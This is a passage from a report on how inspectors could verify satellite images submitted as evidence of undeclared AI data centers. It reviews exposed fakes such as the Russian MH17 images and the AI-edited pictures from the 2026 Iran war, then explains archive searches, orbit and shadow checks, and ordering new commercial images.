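Pixels that have been through several saves usually change little when the image is saved again, but a patch pasted in later may have been through fewer saves and change more. Bellingcat found higher error levels, which measure this change, in square areas around the launchers in the field than in the soil nearby. It also found unusual levels in clouds at the edge of an image of a base, and judged it highly probable that someone had added clouds to hide details.

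Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told *Der Spiegel* that the method was subjective. Neal Krawetz, who runs FotoForensics, the website where Bellingcat ran the test, also criticized how the group had used it. The objection is a good one, because sharp edges and fine texture change more than smooth surfaces even in an untouched photograph, so a metal vehicle on bare soil can stand out without any editing. Shrinking a picture, as the ministry had done, also blurs the traces of earlier saves.

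Bellingcat's report shows how much depends on interpretation. It attributed the error levels in the clouds on the left of the base image to a harmless change of brightness and contrast, yet its summary lists those clouds among the probable additions. The report included comparisons with only a few pictures it considered unaltered.

In 2016 the James Martin Center, an American institute that studies weapons proliferation, examined the ministry's images with a forensic program called Tungstene, StopFake reported. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, said the analysis had found heavy editing, including added clouds and Buk launchers, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. This answers the complaint that Bellingcat had relied on one crude test, but Bellingcat had requested the new analysis, and the underlying image files were still missing. Dutch prosecutors later said that the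 low-resolution copies they received from Russia allowed no further analysis.

The evidence for the false dates is stronger than the evidence that launchers were added. The two launchers in the field image may have been pasted in, or they may really have stood there on an earlier day. Either way, the image does not show that a launcher was there on 17 July.

### A purchased image and the official investigation

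For its other reply, which did not rely on error levels, Bellingcat used readers' donations in June 2015 to buy an image of the base from DigitalGlobe, an American satellite operator whose business now belongs to Vantor. The satellite had taken the image at 11:08 local time on 17 July 2014. The ministry's image was labelled 11:32, without a time zone. That would be 24 minutes after the purchased image if the ministry meant Kyiv time, or 36 minutes before it if the ministry meant Moscow time, which was an hour ahead.

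Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five discrepancies. The launcher that the ministry said had gone was still in the yard, and other vehicles stood in different positions. The other three were in the vegetation, worn patches of grass, and plow marks.

A crew could have moved the launcher within half an hour, so its presence alone didn't prove the ministry's date false. The vegetation was stronger evidence. Bushes in the ministry's "14 July" image were missing from the purchased image taken three days later, and they were already gone in Google Earth imagery from 2 July. They could not have grown back by 14 July and disappeared again by 17 July.

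The purchase also made the evidence easier to check, because others could look up the image's catalog number with the operator. Google Earth added the image to its public archive in June 2016, so readers no longer had to trust Bellingcat's copy. Kyiv Post reported that the image covered Donetsk and the neighboring city of Makiivka.

The official investigators also obtained images. In the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), prosecutors told a Dutch court that the European Space Agency (ESA) had supplied an image of the base from 17 July, with the launcher still in place. They didn't name the satellite, so this may be the same capture that Bellingcat bought. They explained that the launcher had not moved because it was broken and rusting. Ukrainian forces had left it behind when they abandoned the base in early July, and separatists had taken over. Several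 images taken between 30 May and 3 September show the launcher in exactly the same spot, with its upper part turned at the same 45-degree angle.

The prosecutors used the weather to show that the ministry's image of the field, dated 18 July, was taken on another day. The image showed clear ground, but the Dutch meteorological institute found that the area had been under heavy cloud on 18 July.

The investigators had been asking Russia for the original image files since October 2015. Russia answered in March 2020, a week before the trial opened. It said it had not kept the field images because it did not retain any with more than 60 percent cloud, and cloud covered up to 90 percent of the 17 July image and more than 90 percent of the 18 July one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the clear pictures the ministry had shown to the press.

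Exposing the images as false did not show where the missile had come from. A Buk in that field could have reached the aircraft, so the investigators also looked for witnesses, scorch marks, vehicle tracks and intercepted calls. In one call, a separatist commander insisted that his side controlled Zaroshchenske and that nobody had fired from there. The Royal Military Academy of Belgium calculated that a launch from the area was impossible. The Hague District Court (2022) found that the missile came from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had disclosed "inaccurate and fabricated information".

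Archived satellite images were much more useful for refuting the false images than for showing the launch. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, a company that sells images from dozens of satellites had none of the real launch site from 17 July, and cloud spoiled its images from the next two days. The court relied on satellite images together with photographs, intercepted calls and missile fragments.

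### The Tehran Times "before and after"

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the region. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, then posted two overhead images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported that the post had more than 950,000 views.

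The "before" image was real but showed the wrong country. DW matched it to a Google Earth capture of the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, from 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-edited version of the same capture, in which buildings had changed shape and new ones had appeared.

A row of parked cars exposed the copying. The cars were in identical positions in the Google Earth capture and the manipulated image, as the news agency AFP noted in The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. If each of ten parking spaces independently had an even chance of looking the same on two unrelated days, all ten would match about once in a thousand times (½¹⁰). Real parking is less random, since some drivers always use the same space, but a match across a whole row more than a year later is still hard to explain without copying.

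Matching vehicles are weak evidence at a site where nothing moves. The launcher at the abandoned Ukrainian base looked the same for three months because it was broken. Inspectors who use this check should also look at images from other dates to see how often the vehicles normally move.

Fact-checkers quickly exposed the Tehran Times image pair. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) traced the base image on 3 March, a few days after the war began at the end of February. Summers noted that BBC Verify and another fact-checking group had already debunked the claim. Google's detection tool also found a SynthID watermark in the "after" picture.

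But much of the story behind the picture was true. Reuters and the New York Times published genuine images showing damage at the Bahrain base, including to a white dome visible in the false pair. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* says the Financial Times found damage to the American radar system in images from the operator Planet Labs, but doesn't make clear which site the images showed.

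An inspectorate that closed the case after finding the watermark would have correctly identified the image as fake but missed that Iran had damaged American bases. Inspectors would have needed genuine images of both Bahrain, which the picture showed, and Qatar, which the caption named, because images of Bahrain alone would not have settled the claim about Qatar.

### Niamey airport

Gunmen attacked the main airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, and the air base beside it on the night of 28 to 29 January 2026. Images that appeared to show the civilian terminal on fire soon circulated online, and some news reports used one. The published accounts don't identify who made that image.

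Werner (2026) reports in the SpaceNews article *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* how Vantor exposed the fake. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on the day of the attack. The company's staff compared features on the ground and concluded that AI had produced the smoke and fire. Stephen Wood, who directs Vantor's news bureau, added that "it was not even the right airport". The forger may have edited an image of a different airport or used a generator to invent one.

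This case is the closest to what inspectors would do, because Vantor relied on an image that had not passed through whoever posted the fake. The error about the airport is better evidence than the absence of smoke, because a fire can start or go out between two photographs while runways and terminals stay in place.

The account comes from Vantor, which sells satellite images and gains from showing how useful they are. Other sources confirm the attack and some of the damage, but not the details of Vantor's comparison. Channels TV's *What We Know About Niger Airport Attack* (2026) includes a Planet Labs image from 29 January that shows damaged hangar roofs. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* reports satellite evidence of damage to at least three hangars at the air base. This evidence shows that the attack damaged other parts of the site, but it doesn't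 prove that the terminal was intact.

Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026) is a Vantor image of the runway and surrounding bases from the day of the attack, sold for 475 Australian dollars before tax. It is a press picture rather than the full data product, but anyone who doubts Vantor could use it to check whether the layout matches the fake. Neither SpaceNews nor AFP gives a date for Vantor's announcement, so it is unclear how quickly the company identified the fake.

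### Other fakes from the Iran war

On 28 February, Vantor released a picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base, and a very similar color picture appeared on X the same day. The original came from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white, so the color had to be artificial. Wood told SpaceNews he had never before seen anyone digitally alter one of the company's images without permission.

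SpaceNews attributes the colored picture to MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyzes satellite images. DW reports that MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and that the company has said accounts using its name on X are impostors. It is therefore uncertain who colored the picture. The ship really was burning, and the alteration added color to the image.

An account that used MizarVision's name and logo also posted a black-and-white view of Ras Laffan, a gas and refining center in Qatar, under columns of smoke. All the explosions were at nearly the same stage, which suggested that the forger had copied one of them several times. DW found the real storage tanks on Google Earth, laid out as in the picture but without the smoke. Another fake, a color image of burning oil fields in Qatar, still had the visible mark of Google's Gemini model in one corner. Iranian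 missiles had targeted Qatar's gas facilities, so these fakes too were based on a real event.

The painted-aircraft image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the outline of an aircraft on the ground in Iran while the real planes were elsewhere. This was plausible because armies do paint such decoys. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, pointed out that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected a SynthID watermark in it.

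The coordinates were meaningless, so investigators could not use them to search image archives and find out what was at the site. The fake is not evidence either way on whether Iran used painted decoys elsewhere. If a source sends inspectors an image without usable coordinates, they should ask for the location before spending much time analyzing the pixels. A source who has worked at the site should be able to give it.

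DW and AFP reported that false satellite images also circulated during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Neither describes a particular image or how it was exposed, so the comparison below does not include this conflict.

### Which checks exposed the fakes

The table treats the Russian images of the base and the field as separate cases, because different evidence exposed them.

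| False image | Kind | Main checks that exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base near Donetsk, 2014 | Mislabelled capture, probably also edited | Dated archive images; a purchased image from the same day | 9 days for Ukraine's accusation, 10 months for Bellingcat's dating |
| Field near Zaroshchenske, 2014 | Mislabelled capture, probably also edited | Dated archive images; weather records | Same as above; the prosecutors presented the weather evidence in 2020 |
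| Tehran Times pair, 2026 | Mislabelled "before", edited "after" | Original found on Google Earth; SynthID watermark | A few days at most |
| Niamey terminal, 2026 | AI-generated or edited, wrong airport | Operator's image from the same day | Not reported |
| Konarak ship, 2026 | Edited capture | Operator recognized its own image; satellite cannot record color | Not reported |
| Ras Laffan in black and white, 2026 | Edited capture | Repeated smoke; real layout on Google Earth | Not reported |
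| Oil fields in Qatar, 2026 | Probably edited capture | Visible Gemini mark; unrealistic smoke | Not reported |
| Painted aircraft, 2026 | AI-generated; base image unknown | Meaningless coordinates; SynthID watermark | Not reported |

In six of the eight cases, someone found either the picture the forger had started from or another image of the real place. Watermarks helped in three cases, including the two without a matching image. Inspectors should not expect watermarks to help this often, because all three fakes came from Google's tools and nobody had removed the marks.

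General detection software did not settle any of these cases. A detector called ImageWhisperer gave a 73 percent probability that the color picture of burning oil fields was AI-generated, but the picture had a visible Gemini mark in its corner. DW advised caution with such tools.

Nearly all the successful comparisons used images that already existed. Nobody reports ordering a new satellite image to test one of these fakes, although Vantor may have scheduled its Niamey pass because of the attack. The cases therefore provide stronger support for searching archives than for ordering new images.

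The long delay in the MH17 case was due more to limited money and access than to the method. DigitalGlobe's image existed from the day of the crash, but Bellingcat had to raise donations to buy it. An inspectorate with a budget and a contract with the operator could have made the same comparison much sooner.

### What case reports cannot show

A list of exposed fakes leaves out those that were never detected. Suppose forgers release 100 fakes, 50 careless and 50 careful, and fact-checkers catch 45 of the careless ones but only 5 of the careful ones. The published record would then contain 50 cases, 90% of them careless, and readers could not tell from it that half of all the fakes had gone undetected. Likewise, the table's figure of six out of eight describes how people caught these particular fakes, not how often a search for matching images succeeds.

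The documented cases also overrepresent checks that are quick, inexpensive and easy to explain. A journalist can search Google Earth or run Google's watermark test in minutes, and readers can see a row of identical cars for themselves. Few newsrooms would buy several commercial images to investigate a dull picture with a few hundred views. The cases don't show how often these checks lead people to call a genuine image fake, which is the error an honest employee has most reason to fear.

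Most of the forgers were trying to impress people on social media, where a fake can have its effect within a few hours. They had little reason to choose a base image with the right date, remove a watermark or prepare answers to follow-up questions. Someone trying to deceive inspectors would have more reason to do all three, and could check Google Earth for the same mismatches beforehand. The Russian images are the exception, because the ministry presented them as evidence and the authorities later gave copies to criminal investigators. Even so, Russia, which has its own satellites, used images that a free archive could contradict.

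None of these cases involves an AI data center. Most of the fakes showed smoke, bomb damage or vehicles, which can appear or vanish between two satellite passes. A data center stands for years, so inspectors would have many more chances to photograph it. But wars attract satellite operators, journalists and volunteer analysts, who all look at the same few places. A warehouse outside an ordinary town gets much less attention, and a forger could add cooling units to a picture of its roof without anyone outside the inspectorate seeing the fake.

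## Checking a submitted image against archives and orbits

Inspectors can test much of what a submitted image implies without visiting the site, using the coordinates, the date, public databases and a little geometry. They have to locate the scene first because they need its location to search an archive.

### Locating the scene

The inspectors start with features that rarely move, such as road junctions, field edges, streams and neighboring buildings. They mark the same points in the submitted image and in a map of the stated coordinates, then fit one to the other, a process called georeferencing. A simple fit has six adjustable numbers, which shift, rotate, stretch and skew the picture. Each marked point supplies two numbers, so almost any three points will fit perfectly, whatever the picture shows, and only additional points test the match. Ten junctions supply twenty numbers, fourteen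 more than the fit needs. If the image shows the stated place and the ground is flat, the junctions should line up with the map to within a few pixels.

Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from an online map platform, recommends this test because the details of a faked map generally don't match the real ground. The test works against invented landscapes and false locations, but an edited version of a real image will pass because its roads and fields are genuine.

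Inspectors can sometimes find a site even when a source gives only a rough location, though it takes more work. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, describes one such search in its *Methodology*. Its staff had read only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked over the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

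The match worked because Amazon repeats its designs, but that repetition also helps a forger. A genuine picture of the Indiana buildings could pass for one of the Mississippi buildings if inspectors compared only the buildings, so they have to match the surroundings too.

### Looking up the capture

An operator's catalog lists each stored capture with its satellite, time and footprint (the outline of the ground it covers). The inspectors enter the site's coordinates and the date, 14 March, to see which footprints contain the site. Resellers let customers search several operators' catalogs at once. Epoch AI, for example, buys Vantor and Airbus images through the reseller SkyWatch.

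Hiding cloudy captures from the results can exclude a clear image of the hall. SkyFi's *How do I understand the metadata (meta.json) file?*, a help page from another reseller, explains that the cloud percentage describes the whole strip from which the company cut the customer's piece, so a capture marked 80 percent cloudy may still be clear over the hall.

The inspectors can also check the viewing angle and the sun's height in the metadata against the picture. In a slanted view, for instance, roofs lean away from the camera by an amount that depends on the satellite's tilt from straight down:

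lean = building height × tan(tilt)

If the hall is 15 meters high and the tilt is 25 degrees, the roof appears 7 meters to one side of its foundations, or 23 pixels at 0.3 meters per pixel. If the satellite was to the east, every building in the picture should lean west, and taller ones should lean further.

When the catalog does hold a matching capture, the inspectors can get the operator's copy and compare it with the employee's. If the roof is bare in the operator's copy but crowded with cooling units in the employee's, they have found the edit. A comparison can also show that an image is genuine. In March 2026, Iranian media released an image of a large crater at Al Dhafra air base in the United Arab Emirates, and many people thought it was fake. Soar Atlas compared it with Airbus images of the base and found the same damage.

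The significance of a missing catalog entry depends on the satellite. Landsat and Sentinel-2 images are routinely published, so a supposed Sentinel-2 capture that isn't in the public archive is very probably false. Commercial catalogs are less complete because some customers pay for exclusive captures. If one in five genuine commercial captures and every forgery were missing from the catalog, a missing entry would be only five times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine capture. The true share of genuine captures that are missing is not public. Searching the catalog doesn't help with images from military satellites.

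### Whether the satellite could have seen the site

Anyone can use a satellite's orbital elements, a short set of numbers that describe its orbit, to calculate where it was at a given time. The US government publishes the elements for most satellites, and amateurs work them out for many secret ones. Software then gives the satellite's direction and height above the horizon as seen from the site.

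A satellite 600 kilometers up circles the Earth in about 97 minutes. The Earth turns about 24 degrees in that time, so successive daytime passes cross the equator some 2,700 kilometers apart. With a maximum tilt of 30 degrees, the camera reaches about 350 kilometers to either side of its path, so it can photograph a given place at the equator on roughly one day in four. A forger who picks a satellite and a date at random will usually pick a day when that satellite could not have photographed the place, though a careful forger can look up the passes.

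The best public example involves a real image that was in no commercial catalog. In August 2019, President Trump tweeted a very sharp picture of an Iranian launch pad after a rocket failed there. Marco Langbroek, a satellite tracker in the Netherlands, worked out on his blog, SatTrackCam (2019), which satellite had taken it.

He began with the launch platform, which is circular but looks like an ellipse from an angle. The ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis is the sine of the satellite's angle above the horizon. The ratio was about 0.72, which gave an angle of 46 degrees. According to amateur tracking data, an American spy satellite called USA 224 had passed almost directly over the site at 09:43:47 Universal Time. As it moved south, it dropped to 46 degrees above the horizon at 09:44:21. The picture shows the site from the south, which matches that position.

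Langbroek then made a separate estimate of the time from the sun's position. The shadow of a mast pointed about 40.5 degrees east of north, which put the sun at 220.5 degrees. The sun reached that direction at 09:46:25, two minutes after the time he had calculated from the orbit. He thought the shadow measurement could be off by about one degree, or 2.4 minutes, so the two times agree. A picture taken at a random moment in the same hour would have about a one in twelve chance of agreeing within that margin. Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* reports that Michael Thompson, a graduate student at Purdue University, had also identified the satellite from public orbital data.

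A reader objected that the tweeted picture was a photograph of a print, and that a slanted phone could have changed the shape of the ellipse. Langbroek answered that the error was probably small, because a simulated view from the satellite's position matched the picture well. Another reader suggested measuring the slant from the rectangular text boxes on the print. Inspectors could correct for slant in the same way if the employee had photographed a monitor, since the screen should also be rectangular.

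The picture would have failed some common tests for fakes. Soar Atlas advises being suspicious of images much sharper than the 30 centimeters per pixel that major commercial providers offer. USA 224 can in theory reach just under 10 centimeters, and some people at first thought the picture must have come from a drone. Unusual sharpness therefore suggests that an image didn't come from an ordinary commercial satellite, but the source could be an aircraft or a spy satellite just as well as a forger.

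The orbit test is much weaker if the source doesn't name a satellite. Planet's small satellites alone photograph nearly every place on land about once a day, so on most days some satellite could have photographed the site.

### Comparing shadows with the sun

The sun's position depends on the place, the date and the time. Bellingcat's *Suncalc* explains how to use SunCalc, a free website that calculates the direction of a shadow and its length for an object of known height. The length is

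shadow length = object height ÷ tan(sun's height above the horizon)

Suppose the 15-meter hall is at 40 degrees north and the satellite passed at 10:30 in the morning, solar time. The results for three dates are:

| Date | Sun's height | Sun's direction, clockwise from north | Shadow length | Pixels at 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 43° | 149° | 16 m | 54 |
| 14 June | 65° | 125° | 7 m | 24 |
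| 14 December | 23° | 157° | 35 m | 115 |

A June or December picture labeled March would be easy to reject. But in mid-March the shadow shortens by about 20 centimeters a day, less than one pixel, so the test can't distinguish 14 March from 15 March. The sun also follows nearly the same path in late September, and it returns to the same position every year.

Checking shadows, for instance, would not have exposed Russia's false dates for the MH17 images. Bellingcat dated the images to a period starting at the end of May. Russia said its satellites had taken them in mid-July, when the sun is almost as high.

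Time of day is also a weak clue for satellite images. *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025) gives 10:30 as the local time of Sentinel-2's passes, and many other optical satellites also pass in mid-morning, so a genuine image with a false date will usually have shadows from about the right hour.

If the inspectors don't know the height of any object, they can still use the direction of the shadows. When the direction is unclear, Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) recommends measuring shadow length instead. The inspectors can also check whether the shadow of a building they suspect was added implies the same sun position as the shadows around it.

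### Searching for the base image of an edit

A forger who edits a real image can get one most easily from a public map site. The inspectors can search Google Earth's dated views of the place for one with the same vehicles, clouds and shadows, and with roofs leaning the same way. Any one of these may match by chance, but images taken on different days hardly ever share all of them.

For a closer comparison, software can align the submitted image with each candidate and subtract one from the other:

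difference = | submitted pixel − archive pixel |

If the candidate archive image is the base image, it differs only slightly from the submitted image except where someone changed it. If it was captured on another day, the differences are spread over the whole scene. Compression and color changes add some difference everywhere, and an editing model that redraws the whole picture adds more, but the roads, shadows and parked cars in the base image should still line up with those in the submitted one. Identical parked cars exposed the Tehran Times fake.

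The base image for a fake made with Google's withdrawn image tool would have been fairly easy to find, since the tool worked from the imagery that Google Earth was already displaying. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* says the tool's results had the same light, angle and colors as the genuine scene. Searching for the base image also doesn't rely on the watermark, which was less dependable. According to BOOM, Google's own checking tool found no watermark in van Ess's fakes.

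The search may fail if the forger bought the base image privately or got it from a government satellite. Catalog previews are usually too coarse to show cars, so the inspectors might have to buy several images before finding the right one. If they find it, they also learn that the genuine parts of the picture are no newer than the base image. A base image from two years before 14 March would show that the employee's date was wrong, whether or not the employee knew.

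### What the archives can resolve

The archives differ greatly in how much detail their images show and how often the images are taken. The last three columns of the table give the size of each object in pixels, assuming the cooling unit is 3 meters long.

| Archive | Ground sample distance | Time between captures | Earliest images | Hall, 300 m | Substation, 100 m | Cooling unit, 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
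| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m; 15 m in black and white | 8 days | 2013; 1972 for older Landsats | 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | 2015 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 |
| PlanetScope | About 3 m | About 1 day | 2016 | 100 | 33 | 1 |
| SkySat | 0.5 m | Irregular | 2014 | 600 | 200 | 6 |
| Vantor and Airbus | About 0.3 m at best | Irregular | Over ten years ago; varies by place | 1,000 | 333 | 10 |

Landsat and Sentinel-2 images are free. USGS's *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager and Thermal Infrared Sensor* explains that each of the two current Landsat satellites passes over the same place every 16 days, with their passes 8 days apart. Sentinel-2 temporarily has a third satellite, Sentinel-2A. Copernicus' *Sentinel-2A extending operations to meet user needs* says it adds an observation of Europe every ten days, and ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign* says it will operate until 31 December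 2026. The five-day interval in the table is for the other two Sentinel-2 satellites.

PlanetScope, Planet's collection of images from its small satellites, goes back to 2016, according to Planet (2021). Planet's sharper collection, SkySat, held more than 10 million square kilometers of images taken since 2014, according to the same source. That is about 7 percent of the world's land area, or less if the satellites photographed some places repeatedly, so an ordinary warehouse may never have been photographed at that sharpness.

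The table also shows that the hall and the substation are large enough to see in Sentinel-2's free images, so if the employee's picture places them in a field that was really empty, those images will show the empty field.

Invented roof equipment is harder to detect by comparison with Sentinel-2 images. A cooling unit 3 meters on each side covers 9 of the 100 square meters in a Sentinel-2 pixel. If it reflects half as much light as the roof, the pixel darkens by 4.5 percent, and haze could easily have the same effect. A long row of units would darken a line of pixels, but an analyst couldn't tell what had darkened them.

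Roof equipment may be the main evidence that a hall is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a site with computing power equal to that of 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. Inspectors need sharp images to recognize this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends at least 50 centimeters per pixel for most data center features, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or finer for counting the fans on each unit.

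### Using construction to date a building

Workers constructing a building clear the ground, lay roads and foundations, put up a steel frame and then add the roof. Most of these stages are large enough to see from orbit, so there is evidence of a building long before it is finished. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes Van Ess on the value of dated images: "If you know when the picture was taken, you can prove when something appeared."

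OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented examples. The December 2024 date below comes from Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The other dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements.

| Date | State of the site |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete |
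| 28 June 2025 | Building 1 nearly finished, with chillers in place |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 operating; Building 2 still under construction |
| 15 January 2026 | Building 2 looks finished; large substation nearly complete |
| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete |
| 28 July 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 have roofs |

Building 1 took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation, which is quick but not unique. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI follows.

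The Federation's study followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, largely with free images. A Google Earth view from 3 May 2024 shows two construction yards but no building. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October shows the outline of the site and a dark line, which a sharper image from November revealed to be the start of a road. The free October image is consistent with the announcement by Khazna, the company building the site, of the project's start on 15 October.

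Khazna next claimed, on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation's author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, the images let an outsider check a company's account of its site without the company's help.

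In the hypothetical case, the inspectors can work backward from 14 March. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the employee's hall was running on 14 March, its roof was probably finished by mid-October, and land clearing had probably begun before March of the previous year. Sentinel-2 would have passed about 30 times between mid-October and 14 March. If a third of those passes were clear, the inspectors would have about ten images of the finished roof.

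If all ten show an empty field, no hall of that size stood at those coordinates, and both the picture and the allegation about that spot are false. The inspectors should still check the surrounding area before closing the case, because an honest employee may have mistyped a coordinate. The same free image covers the neighboring land, so this takes little extra work.

If the images show a hall being built, the allegation becomes more plausible, even if the employee's picture is fake. They don't prove that the hall is a data center, since a cold store goes through many of the same construction stages. Trucks and loading bays with no large power or cooling equipment would suggest a warehouse. According to the Federation's study, a sharp image taken before the roof went on may show how the builders planned to arrange the rows of computers. A commercial archive might happen to hold such an image,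 but no new image can show the floor once the roof is on.

Looking for construction in archived images helps less if the operator moved computers into an existing building. The images might then show a new substation or generators but no new hall, and for a smaller site they might show nothing useful.

Exterior images also can't reliably show when a finished building starts operating. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight Abilene buildings were already operating. Epoch AI's database now puts the start of Buildings 3 and 4 at about 23 May. Both had looked complete in March, but on 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings.

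### Gaps, mosaics and screenshots

High-resolution images are scarce even for famous sites. Epoch AI's database has five of Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists only two of the Stargate site in nearby Shackelford County, where land clearing began in August 2025. If a forger adds cooling units to a roof, the fake may show a period for which nobody has a sharp image to compare it with.

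Winter makes some gaps longer. Planet says its small satellites photograph only places where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. Because the satellites pass over in mid-morning, this excludes places north of about 56 degrees latitude in mid-December.

Mosaics cause a different problem, because they combine captures from several dates into one picture. Landsat composites on Google Earth Engine, for example, cover periods of 8 days, 32 days or a year. A hall finished in July might be missing from that year's composite or appear only in part. A genuine screenshot of a mosaic may also contain shadows pointing in two directions, or half of a building. Inspectors should find the date of each piece before treating either as a sign of forgery.

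A screenshot that names no sensor gives the inspectors less to search for. They can divide the known length of a nearby road or building by its length in pixels, but this gives only the scale of the displayed image, which may have been enlarged. Shadows, leaning roofs and the smallest visible objects are better clues, which they can compare with the angles and resolutions in several operators' catalogs. They should also ask the employee which program or website was on the screen.

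## Ordering new images from commercial satellites

If no archive holds a sharp image of the employee's hall, the inspectors can order a new one. They may want to do so even when an archive has one, because the employee chose the submitted image and could have altered any pixel in it. The employee has no control over an image that the inspectors order and receive directly from an operator they chose.

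### Why a new image is hard to falsify

A forger with an AI tool can change the submitted image in about a minute. To falsify a newly ordered image, the forger would have to build something on the ground or corrupt the satellite operator's staff or computers, which costs far more and involves people who might reveal the scheme.

Once the inspectors have the new image, the allegation rests on it, and they needed the submitted image only to know where to look. They can leave the submitted image's authenticity undecided. An honest employee may have generated it as an illustration, or a violating state may have planted it with a flaw, but the new image shows what stands at the coordinates either way.

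A fake attachment would still reduce the inspectors' trust in the rest of the employee's account. For example, someone who has faked a picture may also have invented the claim that the hall contains AI chips, which no satellite can confirm.

The source also still chooses the place, so a dishonest source can give the coordinates of a real cold store. This is the easiest way to mislead inspectors who order their own images, since it requires only a map.

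Analysts who have studied the employee's picture may see the same things in a blurry new one. To prevent this, the inspectors can give one analyst only the coordinates and ask for a description of the site. A second analyst can then compare that description with the allegation.

### Choosing the operators

Inspectors have many satellites to choose from. In *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, Moric (2022) counted 300 optical and radar systems in September 2021 with a resolution of 5 meters or better and images available to the public. At 5 meters, the hall would be 60 pixels long. Recognizing the cooling units requires a resolution of about 0.5 meters, which rules out many of these satellites.

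If the employee's file names an operator, the inspectors should look up the capture in that operator's catalog but order the new image from a different operator. A rival state that planted the allegation might have picked an operator it can influence, and the accused state might influence operators in its own territory. Using two operators with different owners in different countries makes either kind of interference harder.

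Customers also have a legal reason to look in several countries. According to Open Nuclear Network, a group that studies nuclear risks using public information, the law limits the resolution at which satellite companies may collect images and the areas they may sell images of. As more countries sell images, each government has less control over what a customer can buy.

Two resellers may sell the same operator's images, so the inspectors should check the satellite's name and the capture time in each product to make sure they haven't bought one picture twice.

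### What the order specifies

An order sets the area, the resolution, the dates, and the most tilt and cloud the customer will accept. Allowing a larger tilt shortens the wait but makes the image coarser. The table shows both effects for a satellite 600 kilometers up, photographing a site at the equator, with a ground sample distance of 0.3 meters when it looks straight down.

| Largest tilt | Reach to each side | Average time for five passes | Ground covered by one pixel at the largest tilt |
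|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 160 km | 42 days | 0.31 × 0.32 m |
| 30° | 350 km | 19 days | 0.35 × 0.42 m |
| 45° | 630 km | 11 days | 0.45 × 0.71 m |

At 45 degrees from vertical, a cooling unit 2.5 meters wide may be only three or four pixels across, instead of eight from directly above. Limiting the angle to 30 degrees keeps every pixel under 0.5 meters but lengthens the wait for an image. Operators with several satellites can offer more frequent passes.

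Operators usually charge by the square kilometer, with a minimum area and a higher rate for urgent work:

cost = price per square kilometer × the larger of the area needed and the minimum area

The hall covers only 0.024 square kilometers, so the buyer would pay for the operator's minimum order area. At an assumed rate of $40 per square kilometer and an assumed minimum of 100 square kilometers, one image would cost $4,000, and one image a month for three months would cost $12,000. Rates vary with the operator, the resolution and the contract.

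Delivery time is mostly the wait for a satellite to pass overhead when the sky is clear, plus the operator's processing. It can be very short when suppliers give a place priority. After the earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, received and analyzed new images every day. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) reports that the agency acquired 157 commercial images of Japan by the end of May, including 130 that suppliers donated through a crisis service. An inspectorate interested in an ordinary warehouse can't expect donations or priority, so it needs a budget and a contract before the first report arrives.

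Whoever orders the image should also ask for the right to show it to the parties, since the accused state will want to examine the evidence against it. The operator Vantor (2026) points out that governments can share commercial images widely because the images are unclassified, but a license may still restrict who can receive copies.

### Waiting for a clear sky

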